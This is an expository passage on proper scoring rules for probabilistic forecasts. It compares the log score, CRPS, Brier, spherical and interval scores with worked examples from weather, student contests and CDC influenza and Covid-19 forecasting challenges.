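The casino that sets odds from its own probabilities makes it possible to express a gain as a rate of return. Let the house set its odds from the baseline's probabilities g, so that a winning stake on outcome i returns 1/gᵢ times the money. A gambler divides all their wealth among the outcomes in fractions wᵢ that add up to 1. If outcome j occurs, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by wⱼ/gⱼ, and its logarithm grows by

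ln wⱼ − ln gⱼ

The gambler can't influence ln gⱼ. The other term, ln wⱼ, is the log score the stakes would get if they were reported as a forecast. Because the log score is proper, the expected value of ln wⱼ is highest when the stakes equal the gambler's own probabilities. The best division of the stake therefore doesn't depend on the odds.

With those stakes, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows on each bet by the gain on that forecast. Over n bets these amounts add up, so

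final wealth = opening wealth × e^(n × average gain)

The geometric mean of the growth factor per bet is e^gain. For the Heathrow forecasts, this is e^0.26, or 1.29, which Roulston and Smith report as an expected 29% increase in wealth per bet at even odds.

A forecaster who is right 84% of the time stakes 84% of their wealth on the likelier answer and the rest on the other, which multiplies their wealth by 1.68 when they are right and 0.32 when they are wrong. The ordinary average of these factors is 1.46, but wealth grows by only 29% per bet in the long run because the factors multiply from bet to bet. Staking everything on the likelier answer raises the ordinary average to 1.68, but gives the forecaster an 83% chance of going bankrupt within ten bets.

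After thirty bets at 29%, the gambler would have about 2,000 times the opening stake. Nobody earns such returns from public weather forecasts, because the calculation makes several unrealistic assumptions:

- The house takes no cut. If it kept 5% of every payout, a gambler who still staked everything would need a gain of more than 0.051 nats to make money.
- The house goes on offering odds based on climatology, for stakes of any size, even though better forecasts are available.
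- The gambler can divide the money among the outcomes in any proportions and reinvests all of it each time.
- The outcomes form a list. For a density forecast, the bets would be on narrow bins.

Hagedorn and Smith (2009) turned the calculation into a way to explain forecasts to the public. Their Weather Roulette expresses the gain as an effective daily interest rate. In the London School of Economics' description, a player might start with one euro and reinvest the total after every round.

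In the betting argument, the house can lose money if it chooses its forecasts by a score other than the log score. Suppose the true chance of frost is 25%, and one model forecasts 5% and another 47.5%. The 5% forecast is closer to the truth and has the better expected Brier score, the squared error of a probability. But its expected log score is worse, at −0.79 against −0.67. If the house sets its odds from the 5% forecast, a gambler who uses the 47.5% forecast will increase their wealth by about 12% per bet.

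Few users of weather forecasts can spread a stake like this. A council, for example, can grit the roads at a cost C, or leave them and risk a loss L if they freeze. It should grit them if the probability of frost is at least C/L. Roulston and Smith show that if users' cost-to-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their average expected loss is a linear function of the expected Brier score. The expected log score has the same relation to the average expected loss of a population in which most users' ratios are near 0 or 1. It suits users with ratios near 0 because they can protect themselves very cheaply against a very large loss, and so need to know whether a small probability is 1% or 0.1%.

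### A student contest scored in bits

In *A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, Lawson (2025) argues for using the log score in the WxChallenge, a forecasting contest used at more than 150 American universities. Players give single values for a city's high and low temperature, maximum wind speed and rainfall the next day. They receive points for their errors, such as one for each degree Fahrenheit and half a point for each knot. Lawson objects that these rules don't reward players for saying how sure they are, and that many players submit an average of the available computer forecasts.

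Lawson proposed two optional games, with a baseline from several weather models set twelve hours before the players' deadline. In one game, players would divide 100 credits between "over" and "under" for a threshold that the models gave a 50% or a 10% chance of being exceeded. The score would be the logarithm of the ratio of the player's probability for the result to the baseline's. At the 50% threshold, a player who puts 80 credits on the right side would gain 0.47 nats, and one who puts 80 on the wrong side would lose 0.92. (Lawson gives the loss as 1.23 bits, but it should be 1.32.) This baseline is much harder to beat than climatology, since a player who copies the models gains nothing.

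The log score is attractive here mainly because gains for temperature, wind and rain forecasts can be added together. Under the existing rules, someone has to decide how many knots of wind error are as bad as one degree of temperature error.

The *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* rejected the paper after mixed reviews, although the proposal had passed an earlier check by the editors. Lawson withdrew it for revision and doesn't report the reviewers' reasons, so we can learn little about the log score from the rejection.

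The other game has a serious flaw, because players would do best by pretending to be certain. They would divide their credits among ten bins, each with a baseline probability of about 10%. The printed formula adds the log ratio for the bin that occurred and subtracts the log ratios for the nine that did not. A player who copies the baseline scores zero. A player who puts 91 credits in one bin and one in each of the others scores about +14 nats even if that bin is wrong, because the eight other bins that did not occur have negative log ratios, and subtracting them raises the score. Scoring only the bin that occurred would make the game proper.

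Even a proper score wouldn't stop all strategic forecasting in a contest. Lawson describes a player near the top of the rankings who makes an extreme forecast on the last day because they can win only if a bold forecast succeeds. That player wants to finish first rather than maximize their expected score, so they would have the same reason to exaggerate under the log score.

### Scores that depend only on what happened

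A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability or density that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The log score is local, but the quadratic score is not, because its penalty for concentration depends on the whole forecast.

With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only local proper score, apart from scaling and added constants. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966 for scores that apply the same differentiable function to the probability of whichever outcome occurs. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019), proved it without assuming differentiability, provided that the score always improves as that probability rises and that reporting one's true probabilities gives a strictly better expected score than any other report.

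The proof for differentiable functions is short. Let s(x) be the score for having given probability x to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster believes that three outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ and considers moving a tiny probability ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1. Compared with an honest report, the expected score changes by about

ε × [p₁s′(p₁) − p₂s′(p₂)]

where s′ is the slope of s. If the bracket were positive, the forecaster would gain by making the move, and if it were negative, by making the opposite move. Honesty can be best only if the bracket is zero, so

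p₁s′(p₁) = p₂s′(p₂)

for any two positive probabilities that add up to less than 1. This makes x × s′(x) the same for every x between 0 and 1. (For two values that add up to more than 1, such as 0.6 and 0.7, compare each with 0.1.) Calling this constant k gives s′(x) = k/x, and hence

s(x) = k ln x + a constant

With only two outcomes, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the condition connects each x only with 1 − x, and many functions satisfy it. One is −(1 − x)², the Brier score with its sign changed. The theorem therefore gives no reason to choose the log score for yes-or-no questions.

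In 1979 José Bernardo allowed the function to differ from one outcome to another. As *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) recounts, this only allows adding an amount that depends on the outcome alone. Subtracting the baseline's log score changes the score by such an amount, so a gain over climatology is also local and proper. The same result holds for densities if the score is a smooth function. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) shows that more scores become available if they can also depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the density at the outcome.

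Uniqueness matters only if we want a score to be local. McCutcheon argues for locality with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads 70%. Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks it has an even chance. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The quadratic penalty, which adds up the squared errors for the three possible results, is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Amy is penalised more only because of her opinion about the die.

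In another of McCutcheon's examples, two forecasters predict whether it will rain in New York and Tokyo, and both treat the cities as independent. The first gives each city a 50% chance of rain. The second gives New York a one-third chance and Tokyo 80%, and it rains in both. The second forecaster does better if the squared errors are added city by city, but the first does better if the quadratic penalty is applied to the four possible combinations of rain and no rain. Under the log score, the second forecaster is ahead by 0.06 nats either way.

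The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the log score treats a mistaken probability of zero as "an unforgivable sin". He also thought it too sensitive to tiny probabilities, since forecasters seldom have good grounds for stating 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10 billion. McCutcheon correctly replies that the difference hardly matters on average. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, stating 1 in 10 billion lowers the expected score by only about 0.0001 nats. But if the event happens, the mistake lowers the forecaster's score by 11.5 nats, which would decide most contests of a hundred forecasts.

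### The case for the CRPS

The CRPS compares the forecast with the outcome at every possible threshold. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below x. After the outcome y is known, the right answer is 0 for thresholds below y and 1 for the rest. The CRPS squares the error at each threshold and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is a penalty, so lower is better. It is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean, and it equals

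average distance from the forecast to the outcome − half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast

This second form shows why weather forecasters find the CRPS convenient. Suppose an ensemble has three members, at 18, 20 and 21 °C, and the actual temperature is 20 °C. The members are 1 °C from the outcome on average. Two random draws from the ensemble, which may pick the same member twice, are 1.33 °C apart on average. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 °C.

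The log score can't be computed from these three numbers, because they are not a density. One solution, called kernel dressing, places a small bell curve on each member and adds the curves together. Someone has to choose the width of the curves, so the log score depends on that choice as well as on the weather model. Roulston and Smith describe another solution, which spreads equal probability between each pair of neighbouring members. It needs a lowest and a highest possible temperature to cover outcomes outside the ensemble, so someone again has to choose a range.

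The CRPS also has the same units as the forecast variable, so a reader can interpret a CRPS of 0.33 °C without knowing what a nat is. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Forecasters can therefore use it to compare an ensemble with a point forecast, whose log score would be minus infinity on almost every day.

Many users also care how far a forecast was from the outcome. If the temperature is 21 °C, a forecast that spreads its probability evenly from 18 to 20 °C misses by much less than one that spreads it evenly from 8 to 10 °C. Both have a log score of minus infinity, but their CRPS values are 1.7 and 11.7 °C.

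Finally, a single large miss affects the average CRPS less than the average log score. If a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C misses by 10 °C, its log score is −14.1, which lowers a hundred-day average by 0.12 nats, a sixth of the gain over climatology in the earlier example. The CRPS for the same day is 8.9 °C, which raises the hundred-day average by 0.08 °C, a fifteenth of the forecast's lead over climatology. For large misses, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, while a bell curve's log score falls with the square of the error. Real World Data Science's *Choosing the right forecast* (2023) describes work by Bolin and Wallin that formally defines this kind of robustness and shows that the log score often lacks it.

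The same article explains a drawback of the CRPS's natural units. In an average over many places, the CRPS gives more weight to places with variable weather. A 10% cut in the CRPS at a station where it is usually 2 °C counts four times as much as a 10% cut where it is usually 0.5 °C. The log score gives equal weight to equal proportional changes in spread, as does a scaled version of the CRPS that Bolin and Wallin propose.

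### Two scores, two rankings

The town's temperature forecasts show how the scores can disagree. In the first three rows, the forecaster's actual errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and only the stated spread differs. The last row is climatology for the date.

| Forecast | Stated standard deviation | Average log score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2 °C | −2.11 | 1.13 °C |
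| Underconfident | 4 °C | −2.43 | 1.31 °C |
| Overconfident | 1 °C | −2.92 | 1.22 °C |
| Climatology | 4 °C | −2.81 | 2.26 °C |

The overconfident forecast is worse than climatology on the log score but almost twice as good as climatology on the CRPS, where it also beats the underconfident forecast. The calibrated forecast is best on both, as it must be on proper scores.

The CRPS rewards the overconfident forecaster for usually being within a couple of degrees. Someone deciding what to wear would agree with that ranking. A gambler who bet on the stated probabilities against odds from climatology would disagree, because they would lose about 11% per bet. Anyone who needed the chance of a rare extreme would also disagree, because the overconfident forecast puts the chance of an error above 4 °C at 1 in 16,000, when the true figure is 1 in 22.

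Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes the same kind of comparison, with one bell curve too wide and another too narrow by the same factor. His main argument against the CRPS uses two forecasts with two peaks each. In a simple version, a cold front may or may not arrive by noon. Anna gives a 50% chance to 8–10 °C and 50% to 16–18 °C. Ben gives 50% to 12–14 °C and 50% to 20–22 °C. The temperature turns out to be 13 °C.

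Ben's forecast gave the outcome a density of 0.25 per degree, so his log score was −1.39. Anna's forecast had ruled it out, so her log score was minus infinity. But the CRPS, for which lower is better, rates Anna's forecast as better, at 1.83 °C against 2.08 °C for Ben's.

This is because 13 °C is exactly in the middle of Anna's forecast. Du shows that a forecast gets its best possible CRPS when the outcome falls at its median, however little probability it placed there, so Anna would get her best score at a temperature she said was impossible. If the temperature were 13 °C every day and a forecaster could only shift this two-peaked forecast up or down the temperature scale, minimising the CRPS would put 13 °C somewhere in the gap between the peaks, where the forecast has no probability.

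According to Du, this contradicts the common claim that the CRPS rewards forecasters for placing high probability near the outcome. He traces the claim to a definition of distance that its inventor had called restrictive. The claim holds for the two forecasts that missed 21 °C, but it fails when the probability is split between two places.

Anna's win seems less absurd when we compare the forecasts at particular thresholds. Ben gave an even chance of more than 19 °C, which Anna correctly ruled out, and Anna gave an even chance of less than 11 °C, which Ben correctly ruled out. The CRPS scores a forecast at every threshold and adds up the results with equal weight per degree, and Ben was wrong over a slightly longer stretch of the scale. This suits a user who cares equally about every threshold, but not one who wants to know how likely the actual temperature was under each forecast.

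Du also argues that a difference in log scores can be interpreted directly, as a ratio of the densities placed on the outcomes, and calculated without knowing the true distribution. A lead of 0.1 °C in the CRPS has no equivalent interpretation. The CRPS can also reverse its ranking of forecasts when wind speed is converted to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed, whereas differences in log score stay the same under any smooth change of scale.

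Du concludes that evaluations should always include the log score, a modest demand. The case for including it is strong when forecasters issue densities and users care about probabilities. When the forecast is a raw ensemble and users mainly want a temperature, the CRPS measures something closer to what they need.

### Equal and opposite errors

Real forecasts are never perfect, so choosing a score partly means choosing which errors to tolerate. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares pairs of forecasts whose errors are the same size but in opposite directions. For example, if the true chance of frost is 25%, the two forecasts might be 5% and 45%.

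| Score | 5% forecast | 45% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.79 | −0.65 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Spherical score (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The spherical score, which is also proper, divides the probability of the outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Machete proves that in such pairs the log score is better for the less certain forecast, the spherical score is better for the more certain one, and the Brier score is equal for both. If the true probability is exactly one half, each of the three scores is the same for both forecasts.

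Two density forecasts get the same CRPS if they differ from the true density by equal and opposite amounts. The results for the log and spherical scores also require that each forecast's errors on the two sides of some central point mirror each other with opposite signs, and that the true density is asymmetric about that point. If the true density is symmetric about that point, the two forecasts also get the same log score.

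This is consistent with the table of temperature forecasts, where the CRPS was better for the overconfident forecast than for the underconfident one. Doubling and halving the spread are errors by the same factor in opposite directions, but they don't change the density by equal and opposite amounts. If two forecasts are both too uncertain, the less uncertain one will tend to get the better log score, so the log score doesn't always favor the vaguer forecast.

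Bias is another reason to state a wider spread under the log score. Roulston and Smith show that the best variance to state for a bell curve is the true variance plus the square of the bias. If the town's forecasts were 1.5 °C too warm on average, a forecaster who couldn't correct this should state a standard deviation of 2.5 °C instead of 2. That would raise the average score from −2.39 to −2.34, while removing the bias would raise it to −2.11.

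Machete thinks the choice of score should depend on the harm each kind of error does. He recommends the spherical score for inflation forecasts, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could cause panic buying. For drought forecasts, the greater danger is understating the chance of drought, which could lead to a water shortage.

### Neural networks trained on the log score

Recent work with neural networks has extended the dispute to training. Yang, Du and Aslett (2026), in *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Framework for Probabilistic Forecasting of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, observe that classification networks usually train on the log score, called cross-entropy. Networks that predict continuous quantities often train on squared error instead, and researchers widely use the CRPS to evaluate their probabilistic forecasts. Some newer forecasting systems generate random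 samples, so, like ensembles, they have difficulty supplying a density.

Yang and colleagues built a network that directly outputs a density, as a mixture of five bell curves for each variable, then uses that density as the input for its next step. They trained it to maximise the average log score over many steps and tested it on the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that are a standard example of chaos. The observations contained random measurement errors.

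They used climatology as the zero of their scale and constructed it by placing a bell curve on every past observation. They also compared the network with a "perfect model", an ensemble of 128 runs of the true equations, which they turned into a density by kernel dressing.

When measurement errors were small, the perfect model was hard to beat. When they were larger, the networks trained over the longest periods matched or beat it at almost every forecast distance. The perfect model had the right equations but a crude estimate of the system's starting state, so other forecasts based on the same observations could score higher. Far enough ahead, the gain of the network trained over the most steps fell towards zero, as it should when a forecaster has no information left and states climatology.

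Yang and colleagues suggest that the log score may partly explain why neural networks have done so well at classification. Their experiment can't test this, because they didn't also train the same network on the CRPS. The experiment does show that a network can learn useful densities from the log score alone, at least for a system with three variables. The network forecasts each variable separately, and a joint density for the many variables of a real atmosphere would be much harder to specify.

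## Influenza forecasts: binned probabilities, altered scores and the move to intervals

Weather forecasters who find the log score too harsh can switch to the CRPS, which is also proper. The organisers of the main US influenza forecasting contest instead kept the log score and softened it in two ways. Both changes gave forecasters a reason to report probabilities other than the ones they believed.

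### Bins and the zero of the scale

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the contest, called FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. In the early years, teams made weekly forecasts of seven quantities for the whole country and ten regions. All seven were based on the percentage of doctor's visits by patients with influenza-like symptoms. Four were its values one to four weeks after the latest data. The other three were the week the season starts, the week it peaks, and the percentage at the peak. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that CDC judged the first season's forecasts qualitatively and introduced the log score in the second.

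Teams submitted a probability for each bin instead of a density. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the percentage targets had 131 bins, of which 130 were 0.1 percentage points wide and covered 0 to 13%, and the last covered everything above. The basic log score is the logarithm of the probability p that the team gave to the bin containing the outcome.

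A uniform forecast over K bins always scores −ln K, so adding ln K to a forecast's score gives its gain over uniform, as it does on Metaculus' discrete questions. With 131 bins, ln K is 4.88, so a forecaster who put 8% in the right bin scores −2.53 and has a gain of 2.35 nats. The number of bins differs between targets, and for a question with 33 weekly bins, ln K would be 3.50.

Dividing a bin's probability by its width gives a density, as with the Borg model's digits. A probability of 0.08 in a bin 0.1 percentage points wide is a density of 0.8 per percentage point, which has a log score of −0.22. Halving the width of every bin would lower a smooth forecast's binned log score by about 0.69 nats and raise ln K, where K is the number of bins, by the same amount, so the gain over a uniform baseline would hardly change.

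The last bin is an exception because it is 87 points wide. A forecast that is uniform over the bins gives it less than 1% of the probability, but a uniform density from 0 to 100% gives it 87%. That density gives each ordinary bin 0.1%, so when the outcome falls in one of those bins, a forecast's gain over the density is 2.03 nats larger than its gain over the uniform-bin forecast. The people who choose the bins therefore set the baseline, as Metaculus' question writers do when they choose a range.

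### Credit for near misses

The first change was to count the probability in neighbouring bins as well as in the bin containing the outcome. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation*, which sets out the rules for one of the early seasons, gives the example of a team that assigns 20% to the season starting in week 44, 30% to week 45 and 10% to week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores ln 0.6 = −0.51, whereas the ordinary log score would be ln 0.3 = −1.20. For the percentage targets, later rules counted five bins on each side, so a forecast got credit for all the probability within about half a percentage point of the outcome.

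The organisers used this "multibin" score because health officials rarely care whether the figure is 2.3% or 2.4%, and because CDC revises its data for months as late reports arrive. A forecaster who was right about the first figure could be a few bins away from the final one. McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2019), in *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, argued that the multibin score is not very sensitive to these revisions.

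The change also raises the uniform forecast's score to −2.48, because that forecast now gets credit for 11 of the 131 bins, or 8.4% of its probability. Adding ln 131 to a multibin score would overstate the gain over uniform by ln 11, or 2.40 nats.

### Seven seasons and 22 models

The largest study from this period used the multibin score. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks et al., 2019) compared 22 models from five research groups over the seven seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. Most of these seasons were over when the groups began collaborating in 2017, so each model had to produce its 233 weekly sets of forecasts using only data that had been available when each forecast would have been made. Some older data had no record of earlier versions, so the teams followed this rule as closely as they could.

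Reich and colleagues exponentiate the average log score, which gives the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigned to values within half a point, or one week, of the outcome.

The baseline is the influenza equivalent of climatology. It uses data from other seasons and does not respond to the current one.

| Target | Historical baseline | Leading model | Gain over baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
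| All seven | 0.20 | 0.37 (Delphi-Stat) | 0.62 |
| Start of season | 0.11 | 0.33 (LANL-DBM) | 1.10 |
| Peak week | 0.17 | 0.35 (ReichLab-KCDE) | 0.72 |
| Peak percentage | 0.13 | 0.38 (LANL-DBM) | 1.07 |

The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores. Delphi-Stat, the overall winner, is a weighted combination of other models from Carnegie Mellon University.

On the weekly targets, a model from Columbia University led with scores of 0.55, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31 for one to four weeks ahead. The uniform forecast scored 0.08, so the model's gain over uniform fell from 1.88 nats at one week to 1.31 at four. Of the 22 models, 15 beat the historical baseline in at least six of the seven seasons at one week ahead, but only 7 did at four weeks.

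The gains for the start and peak of the season overstate the models' forecasting skill. The study kept scoring peak forecasts after the peak, until influenza activity fell below a regional threshold for the last time, and scored forecasts of the start for up to six weeks after it. By then the latest data more or less reveal the answer, which helps a model that uses them but not the baseline, which repeats its autumn forecast. Before the peak, only LANL-DBM assigned an average probability of more than 30% to values within half a percentage point of the eventual peak percentage.

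Subtracting exponentiated scores can also mislead. In New England, the models that beat the baseline had an average exponentiated score of 0.54, against the baseline's 0.37. In the region that contains Texas, the averages were 0.24 and 0.12. Reich and colleagues rank New England first for improvement because they compare the differences, 0.17 and 0.12. In nats, New England's gain is 0.38 and the Texas region's is 0.69. The models in the Texas region doubled the baseline's probability near the outcome, so a gambler betting against the baseline would have made more money there than in New England.

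Revisions to the data limited every model. In the region that contains California, more than half of the first reports eventually changed by over half a point. When the first report was about three points too low, the leading models' scores were 0.29 lower on the probability scale. Faster reporting would raise the best achievable score, which a better model using the same reports can't do. The seven seasons also provide less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the regions tend to have good and bad seasons together.

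### Why honesty does not pay under the multibin score

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, demonstrates that the score is improper with an example that needs only three weeks. A forecaster is sure that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, and she thinks the three are equally likely. If she reports this, she gets credit for all her probability when the peak comes in week 4, but for only two-thirds of it when it comes in week 3 or week 5. Her expected score is

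⅓ ln(⅔) + ⅓ ln 1 + ⅓ ln(⅔) = −0.27

If she claims to be certain of week 4, all three possible peaks are within a week of her claim, so she scores ln 1 = 0 every time. This false report scores higher than her honest one in two cases and the same in the third.

A simple identity explains why this happens. Let d be the number of neighbouring bins counted on each side. Blur the report by sharing each bin's probability equally among that bin and its 2d neighbours. Then, away from the ends of the range,

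multibin score of the report = log score of the blurred report + ln(2d + 1)

The ordinary log score is proper, so the forecaster's expected score is highest when the blurred report matches her belief. For blurring to produce that match, her actual report must be sharper than her belief.

The report with the highest expected score can differ greatly from what the forecaster believes. Suppose she gives the peak a one-third chance of coming in week 4 and a one-sixth chance for each of weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6. To maximize her expected score, she should report 50% for week 3, 50% for week 5, and nothing for week 4, which she thinks most likely. Blurring this report, by averaging each week's probability with those of the two adjacent weeks, gives exactly her belief. Her expected score is −0.46, compared with −0.64 if she reports her belief.

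Bracher applied the same method to the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted in 2016–17. Sharpening them raised the average score on all seven targets, by amounts ranging from 0.03 nats for the peak percentage to 0.11 for one week ahead. The increase for the peak week was 0.05. Reich and colleagues found that, on the peak week, the three best statistical models scored 0.34 and the three best models based on disease-transmission equations scored 0.32. The logarithms of these two scores differ by 0.06 nats. Dishonest reporting could therefore affect a score about as much as the choice between these two types of model.

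The sharpened forecasts of the weekly percentage consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them, like the porcupine forecasts on Metaculus. The Metaculus spikes reflected a true belief that Airbus delivers a whole number of aircraft. The gaps in the influenza forecasts didn't reflect what anyone believed, because a percentage that can reach 2.3% or 2.9% can also fall anywhere in between.

Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. The more likely danger is that a team automatically tunes its model to whatever score the contest uses, and so learns to exaggerate without noticing. The Carnegie Mellon group mostly avoided this by choosing the weights for its combined model using the ordinary log score, as it explains in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*.

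Reich and colleagues had already conceded in their assessment that the multibin score was not formally proper. They defended it on the grounds that public health officials had designed it to measure "accuracy of practical significance" and that it has a clear interpretation. They also cited a suggestion that improper scores derived from proper ones may make little difference in large samples. In their published reply to Bracher, they again stressed usefulness to public health, and the title refers to maximising "public health interpretability".

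The first defence is reasonable, since "the probability it gave to within half a point" is much easier to explain than a log score. The second doesn't work for this score, because the average settles on its expected value as forecasts accumulate, and that value is higher for the false report. Bracher proposed ranking the teams by a proper score and publishing an easier measure beside it, which keeps most of the benefit. CDC went back to scoring the single correct bin from the 2019–20 season, a change that *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes to this exchange.

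### A minimum score of −10

The second change limited the penalty for a very bad forecast. Under the early rules, a team that gave the outcome zero probability scored −10 instead of minus infinity. Read literally, those rules gave a team −13.8 if it assigned the outcome a probability of one in a million, so the team would have scored higher by assigning zero. By the time of the seven-season study, the rule raised every score below −10 to −10.

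Reich and colleagues report that this happened to 2,648 scores, or 0.8% of the total. These scores lower the overall average by 0.08 nats. A minimum of −20 could have lowered it by another 0.08 nats, so the choice of minimum visibly affects the published figures.

A score of −10 corresponds to a probability of 1 in 22,000, so the rule scores every empty bin as if the forecaster had given it that probability. If a forecaster puts all their probability in one bin, the other 130 are treated as holding another 0.6% in total. The probabilities then add up to 1.006, but the proof of propriety requires them to add up to no more than 1.

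Suppose a forecaster sees a 0.2% chance of an extreme season, spread evenly over 40 bins, and for simplicity the score counts only the correct bin. An honest report puts 0.00005 in each of the 40 bins and scores −9.90 if the extreme season arrives. If she leaves those bins empty and scales up the rest, she scores −10 in an extreme season, which is only 0.10 worse and happens once in 500 forecasts. In the other 499 she gains 0.002 nats. Her average gain is a trivial 0.0018 nats, but her forecast now gives zero probability to an extreme season, the event hospitals most need to hear about.

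The incentive grows quickly as the minimum gets closer to ordinary scores. With a minimum of −5, the 130 empty bins would be scored as if they held 88% probability in total. A forecaster whose belief is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point would then do best by assigning zero probability to the outer 17% of it, which would raise the expected score by about 0.10 nats.

Mixing a small uniform probability into the forecast before scoring, as on Metaculus, gives almost the same protection without this problem. With 1% spread evenly over the 131 bins, the score can't fall below −9.48. This lowers the forecaster's score by about 0.01 nats in an ordinary week. The −10 rule gives protection without that reduction, so a careless team has no reason to add the small probability itself.

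### From bins to quantiles

Fixed bins suited seasonal influenza because CDC had public data going back to 1997 and knew roughly where the percentages would fall. There was no such history for Covid-19, weekly deaths ranged from a handful in one state to thousands in another, and the teams were working in a hurry. The organisers of the Covid-19 Forecast Hub therefore asked for quantiles, in the form of a median and the ends of eleven central intervals, from 10% to 98%. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how to score them.

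Take one interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, leaving α/2 on each side. Its interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

Lower scores are better. If an 80% interval for hospital admissions runs from 100 to 200, α is 0.2, and the penalty is 2/α = 10 for each admission by which the outcome misses the interval. The forecast scores 100, the width of the interval, if the outcome is 150, and 100 + 10 × 30 = 400 if the outcome is 230.

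The score is proper for these two quantiles. Raising u by one admission always adds 1 to the score and subtracts 2/α whenever the outcome is above u, so it lowers the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above u is more than α/2. The best u therefore has exactly α/2 of the probability above it, and the same reasoning gives the best l.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m:

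WIS = [½ |y − m| + the sum over the intervals of (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½)

With a median of 140 and only the 80% interval above, an outcome of 230 gives a WIS of (45 + 40)/1.5, or about 57 admissions. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS is close to the CRPS, and for a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error. The score also separates into parts for interval width, predicting too high and predicting too low, so a team can see what went wrong.

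The WIS and the log score differ most on bad misses. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. The first forecast has a slightly better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its tail is heavier. The second has a better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). A hospital planning for the 95% quantile would have prepared 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful, though both numbers are far below 190.

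In the 2016–17 influenza contest, two of the 26 models that Bracher and colleagues compared had good interval scores but very poor log scores, even though no log score could fall below −10. Their central estimates were accurate, but their tails were far too thin. The WIS, which is proper, also agreed very closely with the multibin score, and it apparently gives credit for near misses much as the organisers had wanted.

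### What the quantiles leave out

Nobody can compute a log score from 23 quantiles without adding assumptions. A smooth curve might be good enough between two quantiles, but the quantiles don't show how probability is spread beyond the outermost ones. Two forecasters might submit identical quantiles, with the 99% quantile at 300 admissions, when one thinks 320 is the limit and the other fears 3,000. They would get the same WIS whatever happens. Outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles are not rare in a large project, because with 50 states and 98% intervals, even a perfectly calibrated model will miss about once a week.

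Bracher and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer the WIS, since the log score would depend heavily on those few misses. They add that the log score may be more appropriate where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences. This is often true in an epidemic, and the part of the forecast that the quantiles omit then matters most.

Like the CRPS, the WIS is in the units of the outcome, so an average over states depends mainly on the large ones. Bracher and colleagues defend this, because predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse mistake than predicting 2 when 4 occur. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* gives reasons for transforming the counts before scoring them.

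FluSight also moved to the new format. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers 26 teams that forecast weekly hospital admissions with confirmed influenza one to four weeks ahead, and ranks them by the WIS. Six of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 models did in the second.

### The economists' case for densities

The economists Askanazi, Diebold and two colleagues (2018) argued in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* for abandoning intervals, while epidemiologists were moving towards them. They consider someone who must decide which of two long series of 90% intervals is better. If the intervals in both series contain the outcome 90% of the time, the usual advice is to choose the shorter ones. If one series has shorter intervals but they contain the outcome only 85% of the time, the person needs a rule for trading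 length against coverage.

Simple rules for scoring intervals fail badly. One such rule adds 1 point when the interval contains the outcome and subtracts a fixed number of points per unit of length. When the outcome is hard enough to predict, an honest interval loses more points for its length than it can gain from a hit, so the best response is an interval of zero length, which never contains the outcome.

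The interval score avoids this, but it assumes that the interval leaves equal probability on each side. A forecaster who was asked only for a 75% interval might sensibly give the shortest one. Askanazi and colleagues take a quantity between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0. The shortest correct interval is 0.13 long and contains the outcome 75% of the time, while a second interval is 0.19 long and contains it only 70% of the time. The second still gets the better (lower) interval score, 0.26 against 0.29, because its ends are closer to the quantiles that give the best expected score. Askanazi and colleagues show that several other popular rules have similar faults, and conclude that forecasters should state full densities, which the log score can compare without these problems.

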